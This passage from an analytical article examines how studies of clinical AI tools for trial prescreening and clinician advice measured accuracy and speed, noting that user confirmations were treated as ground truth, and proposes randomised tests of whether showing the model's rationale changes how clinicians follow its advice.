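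The tool was 87% accurate, and a review took less than nine minutes per patient on average. Callies and colleagues describe this as 80% faster than manual review, but they did not time their own users without the tool. The comparison appears to rest on a 2012 study in which manual prescreening took about 50 minutes. Many of the reviews done with the tool may have been easier than those in the older study.

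A deeper problem with the accuracy figure is that Callies and colleagues treated users' confirmations and corrections as the right answers. If a user accepted a wrong status because the rationale was convincing, it counted as correct. Greater trust in the tool would therefore make it appear more accurate. Five of the 30 sites also supplied 86% of the labels, so a few users who readily accepted the tool's answers could have had a large effect on the figure.

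The 87% figure may still be right, and users did correct many assessments. But a hospital that monitors its own tool by counting corrections will have the same problem, because a falling correction rate could mean the model is improving or reviewers have stopped checking. Having a second person judge a small sample without seeing the model's output would help distinguish the two.

### Why none of these studies isolates the reasons

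| Study | What reviewers saw | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| TrialGPT 2.0, two clinicians | Category, scores, evidence, concerns, missing information and rationale | The same clinicians without the tool |
| TrialGPT 2.0, tumour board | The system's trials beside those from the usual search | The usual search alone |
| AI Consult | Colour, rationale and suggested action | The same record system without the tool |
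| RECTIFIER | Charts marked eligible; no information on whether reasons appeared | Manual screening |
| Cancer prescreening | Highlighted eligibility cues, according to Massive Bio | Staff alone and AI alone |
| Inato's tool | Status, rationale and quotations for each criterion | Published estimates for manual review |

None of these designs isolates the effect of showing the model's reasoning, which would require one group to see its decisions with reasons and another to see the same decisions without them. The radiology experiment with GPT-4 came closer by varying the format of the advice, but the accuracy varied too.

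Penda could make this comparison fairly easily. Its software could randomly omit the rationale from half of the red pop-ups but keep the colour and the suggested action. Experts who did not know which version an officer had seen could then judge how well that officer used the advice. A few thousand alerts would probably show whether the rationale makes officers more likely to follow good advice.

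Learning whether showing the reasoning also makes clinicians follow bad advice would take much longer. The experts considered the advice unsafe or inappropriate in only 42 of the 1,000 alerts in the Kenyan trial, so they would have to review about 9,500 alerts to find 400 such cases. Researchers can plant errors in a vignette instead, but nobody could justify planting them in the care of real patients. For prescreening, a hospital could plant errors in the records of past patients whose eligibility it has already settled, since this would harm no one.
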